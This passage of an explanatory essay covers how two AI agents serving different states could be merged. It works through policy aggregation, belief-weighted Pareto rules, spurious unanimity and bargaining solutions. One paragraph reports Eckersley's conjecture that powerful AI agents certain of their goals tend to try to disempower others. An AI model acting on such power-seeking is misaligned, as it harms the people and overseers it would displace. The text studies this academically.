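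*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting to an agent's possible policies, each of which specifies what the agent does in every state of its environment. The parties agree on how the agent's actions change the environment, but each has its own reward function. There are too many policies to rank individually, so the paper represents each policy by how often the agent would take each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each party ranks a policy by the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the party likes less. Doubling a party's rewards doesn't change these shares.

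If A and B face a single decision between P, Q and R, the solid is a triangle containing every lottery over the three plans. A prefers Q to 80% of these lotteries, and B prefers it to 60%. The volume version of the Borda count adds these shares, so Q scores 1.4, while P and R score 1 each. If Q is worth only 1 to each party, each prefers it to just 10% of the lotteries. An even chance of P or R then wins, as each party prefers it to 72% of the lotteries. The rule distinguishes the good Q from the bad one because a ranking of all lotteries shows how strongly each party prefers one plan to another, which a ranking of the three plans leaves out.

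Alamdari and colleagues adapt two ideas of fairness in the same way. Under the first, a group that makes up 60% of the parties can veto 60% of the policies by volume, and likewise for any other percentage. The second selects the policy with the highest guaranteed rank, meaning that every party prefers it to at least a certain share of the policies, and that share is as large as possible. They prove that this share is at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, however many parties there are. The proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of mass. For each party, the policies exactly as good as this one lie on a flat cut through the solid, and a theorem of geometry guarantees at least 1/*e* of the volume on either side. The choice of this policy ignores the parties' preferences, so they also give an algorithm that searches for a better one. For A and B, the best guarantee comes from a lottery that gives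 Q with a probability of about 91% and R otherwise. Each party prefers it to exactly two thirds of all lotteries.

Some versions are hard to compute. Finding the policy that the largest number of parties prefer to at least 90% of the alternatives is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though standard optimization software handled the problem in the researchers' experiments. In these, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time. When each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, maximizing the plain sum of rewards almost ignored one party. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, averaged 0.44 for the sum and 0.02 for both the highest guaranteed rank and the Borda count. But the researchers had given the parties' penalties randomly chosen scales, so the plain sum was bound to favour some of them. They did not test a sum of range-scaled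 rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that volumes work better than this simpler fix.

Volumes also depend on how one describes the options. Suppose the agent can carry out P in two ways, and neither A nor B cares which. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, with more of its volume near P. The lottery with the highest guaranteed rank now gives Q with a probability of about 85% and P otherwise. A's expected utility rises from 7.3 to 8.3 and B's falls from 6.3 to 5.1, although nothing that either cares about has changed. Every party also has the same vote or veto, however strong the party is.

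### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions. Eckersley bases this argument on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. The argument does not rely on Arrow's theorem, because Eckersley thinks incomparable preferences may not be a problem for AI systems.

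The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles for ranking populations conflict. One is that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Another is that adding people with good lives, while making everyone else better off, does not make things worse. Combined with two principles that favour equality and higher welfare, these imply that a population is better than itself. Any complete ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

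Eckersley concludes that such a system should be uncertain about which outcomes are better. It could have a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could assign probabilities to different rankings. With a partial ranking, the system must leave at least two of the comparisons in a circle undecided. With probabilities, a circle of *n* steps means that the system must violate at least one principle with a probability of 1/*n* or more. If every probability were lower, they would add up to less than 1, leaving some chance that all the principles hold together, which is impossible. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will do so only when others threaten a wide range of goals. The evidence is mainly an analogy with totalitarian politics.

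Some philosophers respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, such as that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. For a merger of AIs, there is a more direct reply. The conflict is between moral principles and does not arise from combining the parties' preferences. If A and B each have a utility function, any weighted sum of the two ranks every outcome without cycles. If A's own values include principles that conflict, A had no utility function to begin with, and the problem existed before the merger.

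Uncertainty also does little to settle what the merged agent should do. A partial ranking that contains only the preferences A and B share doesn't rank any of the plans P, Q and R against each other. An agent that assigns probabilities to several utility functions and maximizes the expected result is still maximizing a weighted sum, with the probabilities as weights, so it still needs a common scale. Eckersley suggests other ways to act under uncertainty, such as asking human supervisors. But the merged agent's supervisors would come from two states and would disagree about exactly the cases in which it needed their help.

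## Merging agents that hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on the probability of every outcome, but two AIs that act for different countries may disagree. One may have data that the other lacks, or they may start from different priors, the probabilities that each holds before the merged agent makes its observations. If the priors differ, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utility functions with fixed weights can be worse, by both parties' own estimates, than another agent they could have built.

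### A bet on the colour of a cake

In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will either split a cake between Alice and Bob or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so before they see the cake, both prefer this policy to an even split.

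A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is *w*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*w*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*). Bob therefore gets everything if *w* is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if it is above 2/3, and they share the cake if it is in between, whatever the colour. Using the colour to break ties doesn't help. At *w* = 1/3 the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half. Likewise, Bob never gets more than half at *w* = 2/3.

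Wei Dai's 2008 proposal has the same problem. *trade or merge?* specifies that the third AI should use a linear combination of the original AIs' priors as well as of their utility functions. With equal weights, the robot would assign red and green equal probability and value each outcome at the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score under Dai's formula |
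|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Even split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| All to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 15 |

The robot splits the cake, although Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet.

### Weights that follow the evidence

The geometric argument for a weighted sum still works when beliefs differ, provided that each axis shows one party's expected utility according to that party's own beliefs. A Pareto optimal policy therefore maximizes

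*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's. These weights are fixed, but they apply to the policy as a whole, judged before the robot has seen anything.

To find out what the robot should do after an observation, we can break each expectation into parts. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over everything the robot might observe, of the probability she gives to that observation times the utility she would then expect. Bob's is the same sum with his probabilities. The robot can choose a separate action for each observation, so it maximizes the total by choosing, after observing *o*, the action *a* that maximizes

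*w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*, *a*]

Critch and Russell prove that this also holds over many steps. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights for which the agent follows this rule at every step. Here *o* is everything the agent has observed so far, and P₁(*o*) is the probability of those observations under Alice's prior, given the agent's past actions. The agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and multiplies each party's initial weight by the probability of the observations under that party's prior. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

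Suppose that Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets it. The robot follows the same policy whenever Alice's initial weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

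Not every disagreement leads to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the weights after "red" would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each, less than the split.

Small disagreements can still have large effects if they concern many observations. Suppose A and B, the two states' AIs, start with equal weights and agree to divide their fuel after watching 100 independent events. A thinks each event has a 60% chance of happening, and B thinks 50%. If 60 of them happen, A's weight rises to 0.88. With the utility of 10√*x* from the earlier example, A then gets about 98% of the fuel. If they watch 1,000 events and 600 happen, B's weight falls to less than one in 500 million. B could rationally have agreed to this because it expected about half the events to happen, in which case A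 would have lost just as badly.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which contains the first version of the theorem, calls the result a little counterintuitive. An agent built to Dai's formula would average the two priors, so as evidence came in it would rely more on the beliefs of the better predictor, but it would keep the same weights on the two goals. A Pareto optimal agent must also give more weight to the better predictor's goal.

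Critch also describes the rule using an imaginary weighted coin. The merged agent behaves as if somebody had tossed the coin at the start and hidden the result. Heads means that the world works as Alice believes and that her goal is the right one to pursue, and tails means the same for Bob. As the agent learns about the world, it becomes more confident of one result, and so of one goal. Critch suggests that a person who behaved roughly like this might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question. The coin is a fiction, since Alice's skill at predicting colours is no evidence that she deserves cake. But it is useful because it turns the problem of serving two parties into an ordinary planning problem for one agent.

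### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, used this method to build a small working agent. They tested it in a version of FrozenLake, a standard environment in which an agent moves across a grid towards a goal, with two kinds of goal. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the lake is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent planned in advance rather than learning by trial and error, using a set of 331 possible ways to divide its confidence between the two principals' models.

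In the first run the lake was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 once it had made eight successful moves in a row, by the ninth frame. The second principal's prior gave such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the first principal's gave it 100%. The ratio of their weights had therefore moved by a factor of about six in the first principal's favour.

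In the second run the lake was slippery, and the agent's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Under this rule, a party that is certain what the agent will observe loses its whole share of the merger if it is wrong.

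Desai and colleagues also examined how the losing principal would see its prospects as the agent moved. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the two paths, assuming the loser's beliefs were true, and averaged the reward. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal could tell after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

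The proof already guaranteed that the agent would change goals in this way, so the simulations of the losers' prospects are more informative. They show that a party can remain optimistic for some time and then lose almost everything within a few steps. Referees for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, wanted tests in more realistic environments. One doubted that parties would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. The cake bet is fair in advance, since Alice and Bob both expect 27, but one of them always gets nothing.

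### Why no single set of beliefs will do

Economists had found the underlying conflict decades earlier. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone, and its values from their values alone. They proved that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and always gives Pareto optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a dictator.

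Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. Mongin assumed that every member, and the group itself, meets the statistician Leonard Savage's conditions for rational choice when the probabilities are not given, which imply that each has one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the group must strictly prefer whatever all its members strictly prefer, then either its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. No group preferences that meet Savage's conditions also satisfy the strong Pareto condition. Both results depend on technical conditions that make the members' beliefs and utilities sufficiently independent of one another.

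In a simplified version of the problem, Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red, and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance. There are two prizes, and only Alice cares who gets the first and only Bob cares who gets the second. Alice is indifferent between winning the first prize if the cake is red and winning it in a lottery with a 90% chance. Bob is indifferent too, since he doesn't care about that prize. By Pareto indifference, the group must also be indifferent, so if it gives Alice any weight, it must think the cake has a 90% chance of being red. By the same reasoning about the second prize, if it gives Bob any weight, it must think the chance is 10%. It can't think both, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob.

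The impossibility result doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's agent, because the agent doesn't have a single utility function of the kind Savage requires. It prefers to give the cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, as if it cared about the colour, though neither Alice nor Bob does. That makes it irrational by the usual standard, as Dai had suggested a merged agent might have to be, but only in a limited sense. Once we add the imaginary coin to its model of the world, it maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way.

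Vague beliefs remove the conflict only in some cases. Suppose each party treats a range of probabilities as plausible and prefers one plan to another only if it does better across the whole range. By an earlier theorem of Danan and colleagues, a group can then give weight to all its members as long as their ranges have at least one point in common. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers parties that find some probabilities more plausible than others. Such a group has to ignore somebody unless there is one probability distribution that every member finds most plausible, and even a slight difference between members rules this out. A and B would therefore gain little by allowing for uncertainty in their forecasts if their best guesses still differed.

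### Spurious unanimity

These theorems force a choice between giving the group coherent beliefs and respecting every unanimous preference. Many economists would give up the second. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that some unanimous preferences carry no moral weight. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge, but for contradictory reasons. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and customs that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest cherish that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing important.

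Mongin imagines an outside observer who must decide what is best for the country. The observer has to rely on people's reasons for preferring the bridge, because their preference is not in itself a reason to build it. But those reasons conflict. Mongin calls such agreement spurious. It gives the observer no reason to build the bridge or to reject it.

The cake bet is a clear case of spurious unanimity, because Alice and Bob agree to it only because they disagree about the colour. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) observe that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Two people who trade because they like different things can both gain, but if they trade because they expect different things, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose that a unanimous preference should count only if a single belief could justify it for everybody. No such belief exists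 for the cake bet, because it favours Alice only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

Agreement can be spurious even when the parties hold the same beliefs. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians both think an event has somewhere between a 20% and 80% chance of happening. A reform would be worth 30 to one of them and −70 to the other if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, since each can point to a plausible probability at which they would expect to gain from the reform. Yet the reform would give them an average utility of −20 whether or not the event happens.

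Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) had already proposed a fix in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They apply Pareto indifference only when all the parties agree on the probability of every outcome the options might produce. This restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions and its beliefs are a linear combination of their beliefs. Dai's formula has the same form, so there is a principled case for it, at least for someone judging on behalf of a whole society.

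Their own example is a duel between two gentlemen, each of whom values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing (which is fatal) at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both want to fight. Under equal weights, the group's utility is −2 whoever wins and 0 if they don't fight, so the group prefers that they don't.

Averaging beliefs has a further drawback when the group has to learn. If the members each update their beliefs on new evidence and then average them, they generally get a different result than if they had averaged first and updated afterwards. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under mild conditions, a group avoids this only if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. To combine beliefs geometrically, the group raises each member's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects that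 member's influence, multiplies these together, and rescales the results across outcomes to add up to 1. With equal influence, Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% still give 50%, so a robot that followed this rule would also split the cake.

Unlike Mongin's observer, each AI deciding whether to merge needs a reason of its own to join, which comes from its own beliefs and goals. Critch argues that if the agreed policy leaves out a bet that both parties want, adding it makes both better off by their own estimates. Gilboa and colleagues accept something similar about the duel. They claim only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that it shouldn't take place.

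Dai's second example from 2008 shows what can happen if a merged agent refuses such bets. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. If they stay separate, each will try its own and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged agent with averaged priors would give each combination a 45% chance, so a try would be worth only 1.35 units. That is less than the 2 units the dollar could otherwise provide, so the merged agent would leave the safe alone. Dai points out that the AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. An agent that followed Critch and Russell's rule could try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI was right, which both AIs could accept.

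But the safe also illustrates Mongin's concern. At most one of the combinations can be right, so the two AIs would together spend $2 to obtain contents worth $1.50 to either of them. An outsider who knew nothing about locks could predict that they would lose money overall. Each AI is willing to go ahead because it expects the other to bear the loss.

The reply to Mongin therefore works for the AIs, but less well for the people they act for. The citizens of the two states may not share their AI's confidence, and one population will bear the loss. The citizens could reasonably forbid their AIs to bet on differences in belief. But each AI may then expect to do better alone, so some mergers that would have brought other benefits won't happen.

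### After the bet is lost

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing, and he would much rather have the even split he turned down. He may not think he made a mistake, since his prior gave red a 10% chance and he can blame bad luck. Critch and Russell note that policies like this could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold the contract after its bets are settled, but their theorem gives the loser no reason to do so.

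In a complete merger, the loser has no resources left to withdraw. But the principals usually still exist alongside the merged agent and may keep some control over it, a possibility Critch and Russell leave to future work. A state whose AI has lost most of its weight could try to shut the merged agent down or seize its hardware. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the research organisation Forethought considers agreements that would give more influence to people who staked their wealth on predictions or values that were later vindicated, but warns that such contracts might be unenforceable.

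The parties could make defection less tempting by limiting how far the weights can move. For example, A and B could agree that neither weight will fall below 0.2. The loser would then still get about 6% of the fuel instead of almost none. Each would give up some of what it expected to win, so the agreement would no longer be Pareto optimal by the theorem's standard. That loss may be worth accepting if the loser would otherwise break the contract.

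### Disagreements that last

The theorem also assumes that the parties' disagreement is common knowledge. This means that they all know each other's beliefs, all know that they know them, and so on, and that none of them wants to change its mind as a result. In practice, learning that another party disagrees is often a good reason to reconsider, because that party may know something relevant that you don't.

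Mongin gives an example that shows how much it can matter whether people share their estimates before their beliefs are merged. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and the question is whether the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning 0 or 2. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person's is probably black, and so gives an even number only a 10% chance. If both people report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white, and that the number is certainly even. A merged agent that averaged their reports would put the chance at 10%, and so would one that calculated each party's expected utility from that party's reported beliefs. If the two people had first told each other their estimates, both would have worked out the right answer.

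The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with the same prior can't disagree once their updated probabilities are common knowledge. A disagreement that survives full discussion must therefore come from different priors, and the theorem about merging applies only to disagreements of that kind. If A and B merge before comparing what they know, the merged agent will shift weight between them because of differences that a conversation could have removed.

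A may want something in return for having that conversation. Critch suggests that a party with useful private information could trade it for a larger weight in the joint goal, which the other might accept because better information would help it choose a better policy. One possible method is for each party to state what it would believe given each belief the other might hold. They would then look for a pair of beliefs that neither wants to revise. There may be several such pairs, and Critch leaves open how the parties should choose between them.

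## Setting the weights by bargaining

A merged agent can be Pareto optimal whatever weights A and B give their goals, so they need another way to choose the weights. Bargaining theory picks one point on the Pareto frontier, the line of Pareto optimal results that runs from P through Q to R, and the weights follow from that point. The choice of point depends only on which pairs of utilities are attainable and what each party gets if they fail to agree. We first assume that both get 0 without an agreement.

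### Nash's solution

Nash assumed that the two bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. He required a rule for such bargainers to meet four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, puts in roughly this form:

- Pareto optimality: the rule picks a Pareto optimal agreement.
- Symmetry: if the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utilities.
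- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not, the rule still chooses it.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than the disagreement point, it picks the one that maximizes the product of their gains,

(*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂)

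where *x* and *y* are A's and B's expected utilities and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without an agreement. The product is 0 for P and for R. For Q it is 8 × 6 = 48, and no lottery does better, so Nash's rule picks Q. Multiplying B's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the choice unchanged, so A and B don't have to agree on a common unit first.

The example illustrates the proof. Since the units are arbitrary, A's utility can be measured in units of 8 and B's in units of 6. Q becomes (1, 1), P becomes (1.25, 0) and R becomes (0, 1.67), and no attainable point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. If A and B could also reach every other point with positive coordinates that add up to 2 or less, their positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to pick (1, 1). Q is still available when those extra points are removed,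 so by contraction independence the rule must also pick Q in the original problem.

Nash's own example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill has no way to compensate Jack for the other goods that would lose him less utility. If the numbers were amounts of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack enough to leave each of them 9 better off. Two AIs are in the same position as traders with money if they can transfer something that both value in proportion to its amount, which might be true of computing power.

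### Two rival rules

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. If P becomes impossible, A's best possible result falls from 10 to 8, yet Nash's rule still picks Q. One might expect A to do worse, because it can no longer offer to drop its claim to P if B drops its claim to R.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced this condition with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when new agreements become possible, provided they don't raise the best result the other party could hope for. Nash's rule fails this test. Suppose A and B know only of P, R and a plan M that is worth 6 to A and 7 to B. Nash's rule picks M. If they then discover Q, the rule switches to Q, although M is still available. B drops from 7 to 6, and so would be better off if nobody looked for Q.

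The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's largest possible gain is the most it could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than the disagreement point. Here that is 10 for each party, and the fraction is two thirds, so both get about 6.67 from a lottery with a 5/6 chance of Q and a 1/6 chance of R. If P becomes impossible, A's gain falls to 5.71 and B's rises to 7.14.

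The egalitarian rule gives both parties equal gains. Here it gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because the most each party could gain is the same. Under the egalitarian rule, no party loses when new agreements become possible, whichever party they favour. But the rule is not scale invariant. If we multiply B's utilities by 10, A gains 9.68 and B gains only 0.97 on its original scale. The rule can also choose an agreement that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. It suits parties that already have a common utility scale, which A and B don't.

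A would rather use Nash's rule, which gives it 8, and B would rather use either of the others. They could settle this with a game that Kıbrıs describes and the economist Eric van Damme studied in 1986. Each party names a rule. If A names Nash's and B names Kalai and Smorodinsky's, A is asking for 8 and B for 6.67, which is more than they can have together. They then discard every agreement that gives either party more than it asked for, and apply both rules to the rest. Nash's rule still picks Q, but B's rule now gives B only 6.25, then 6.10 in the next round, and approaches 6 as the rounds continue. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium of this game is for both parties to name Nash's. This supports using Nash's rule only if the parties accept the game, and a game that works by discarding options is bound to favour a rule whose result doesn't depend on the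 discarded options.

### A better fallback for one side

Suppose B's state could carry out a smaller project alone, worth 5 to B and nothing to A. The disagreement point is now (0, 5). On the edge of the frontier between Q and R, B's utility is 10 − *x*/2, so B's gain over the disagreement point is 5 − *x*/2. The product *x*(5 − *x*/2) is greatest when *x* is 5. Nash's rule therefore gives (5, 7.5), which A and B can reach with a lottery that has a 5/8 chance of Q and a 3/8 chance of R.

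A can now get at most 8.33, because any agreement must leave B with at least 5. B can gain at most 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 55% of its largest possible gain.

| Rule | Condition it gives up | B gets 0 alone | B gets 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Monotonicity | (8, 6) | (5, 7.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Contraction independence | (6.67, 6.67) | (4.55, 7.73) |
| Egalitarian | Scale invariance | (6.67, 6.67) | (3.33, 8.33) |

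Under every rule, A gets less because of a project that B never carries out. Each AI therefore has a reason to improve its own fallback and to threaten the other's. All three rules depend only on utilities, which Kıbrıs notes has drawn criticism. A fallback of 5 counts the same whether B's state built it up over years of investment or stole it from A's state.

An equally weighted sum has the opposite problem, because it ignores the disagreement point. If B could get 7 alone, equal weights would still select Q, which is worth only 6 to B, so B would refuse to merge.

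### From a bargain to an instruction

The merged agent needs a goal, so A and B have to turn their chosen point into weights. Under Nash's rule, the chosen point maximizes the plain sum of the parties' utilities when each is measured in units of that party's own gain, as in the proof. Each party's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by its gain. At Q the gains over (0, 0) are 8 and 6, so A's weight is 3/7 and B's is 4/7. In this example, any weight for A between 1/3 and 3/4 would also lead the merged agent to choose Q.

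Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, uses the same property as a general test. An outcome is acceptable only if the utilities can be scaled so that it is both efficient (it maximizes their total) and equitable (the parties share the profit fairly). The scaling factors are then the merged agent's weights.

Weights alone can't single out the point (5, 7.5). The gains there are 5 and 2.5, so the weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. With these weights, Q, R and every lottery between them score 6.67. An agent that knew only the weights could follow its instructions perfectly by carrying out Q for certain, leaving B with 6, or R for certain, leaving A with nothing. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a slightly higher weight for A selects Q and a slightly lower one selects R. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a defence of sums, acknowledges that a product can single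 out a point on a straight stretch of the frontier where a weighted sum can't.

A and B must therefore write the lottery into the agent as well. An instruction to break ties by lot would be as fragile here as it was for the paperclip and staple AIs, so it is safer to hold the draw before the agent takes over. With probability 5/8, the agent gets weights of 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, which select Q. Otherwise it gets 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B, which select R. With either pair of weights, the selected plan scores far enough above the alternatives that small surprises don't change the choice.

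If the parties are dividing something like fuel, the frontier is curved, each point on it has its own weights, and the parties don't need a random draw. If they hold different priors, the bargain sets only the initial weights, which then change as evidence comes in.

These calculations assume that the negotiators know the whole frontier. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) built a diffusion model that proposes divisions without knowing the frontier. The model starts with random numbers and refines them in steps. In the last steps, the researchers steer it towards a larger product and away from divisions that leave a party below its fallback. Its efficiency was 99.45% on artificial problems with known solutions, but 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations. Two AIs could agree to use Nash's rule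 and still miss much of the possible gain because they don't know which plans are open to them.

### Patience and caution

Nash's conditions describe the result of a negotiation without describing the offers that lead to it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two parties, A and B, divide one unit of something they both want. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for A and by δ₂ for B, both less than 1.

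Let *x* be the share A keeps when it proposes and *y* the share B keeps when it proposes. A should offer B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting for its own turn, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, B's offer satisfies 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Together these give

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

A proposes this division in the first round and B accepts. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for A and 2% for B, A gets about 67%. If the reduction is 1% for both, A gets 50.25%, and this small benefit of moving first disappears as the reduction approaches zero. An AI whose state is about to lose a technological lead has a lot to lose by waiting, and will get worse terms if its rival knows that.

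In 1986 Rubinstein, Ken Binmore and Asher Wolinsky showed that the division approaches Nash's solution as both parties become more patient. If one party remains more patient than the other, the result approaches a weighted version of Nash's rule, which maximizes

(*x* − *d*₁)^*p* · (*y* − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*)

where *p* measures A's bargaining power. This version meets all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. Suppose A has a bargaining power of 2/3 and B can again get 5 alone. The rule now picks (6.67, 6.67) instead of (5, 7.5), so A gains from its patience. But both points lie on the edge between Q and R, so the weights in the joint goal are still 1/3 and 2/3. Only the lottery changes, with the chance of Q rising from 5/8 to 5/6. Anyone who inspected the merged agent's weights alone would not find out which AI had bargained better.

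Aversion to risk also lowers a party's share. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country wants to join the European Union and must agree with it on a tariff, *t*, between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff on European goods and the Union wants a low one, but both prefer any deal to none. If their utilities are *t* and 1 − *t*, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country's utility is √*t* instead, it prefers a certain tariff to a gamble with the same average, and Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/3. When the tariff is 1/2, lowering it by 1% of its value raises the Union's utility by 1% but lowers the country's by only about 0.5%, so the product of the two utilities rises. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also favours the Union, though less, with a tariff of 0.38.

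The effect matters for goals as well as temperaments. When A and B each get a utility of 10√*x* from a fraction *x* of their fuel, Nash's rule gives them half each. If A's utility were instead proportional to its fuel, A would get two thirds. An AI that acts for people who mainly want secure and comfortable lives may have a goal like B's, where each extra unit of resources adds less utility. In a bargain between them, an AI that wants as much of something as possible would get the larger share, even if it were no stronger.

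### Three or more parties

With a third AI, C, two of the parties can leave the other out. Suppose all three can pay each other in computing power, which each values in proportion to its amount, so that only totals matter. Any of them alone produces nothing. The larger groups can produce these totals:

| Group | Total |
|---|---|
| A and B | 11 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

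A plain version of Nash's rule would give each AI 4, since that maximizes the product of the three gains. But A and B would then have 8 between them, and could get 11 by merging without C. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could do better by leaving. Every division in the core gives A and B at least 11 together, so C gets at most 1.

The Shapley value instead divides the total according to contributions. Suppose the three AIs join one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total. C adds nothing if it comes first, 6 if only A has joined before it, 3 if only B has, and 1 if it comes last. Averaging over the six possible orders gives C 1.83, A 5.83 and B 4.33. This is the only method that divides the whole total, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, treats interchangeable parties alike, and gives the same answer whether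 the parties divide two projects separately or together. Yet A and B together get only 10.17, less than the 11 they could produce without C, so they would still prefer to leave C out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the Shapley value to the machine learning problem of crediting each of several learning agents for a shared reward, and the core to the stability of such a scheme.

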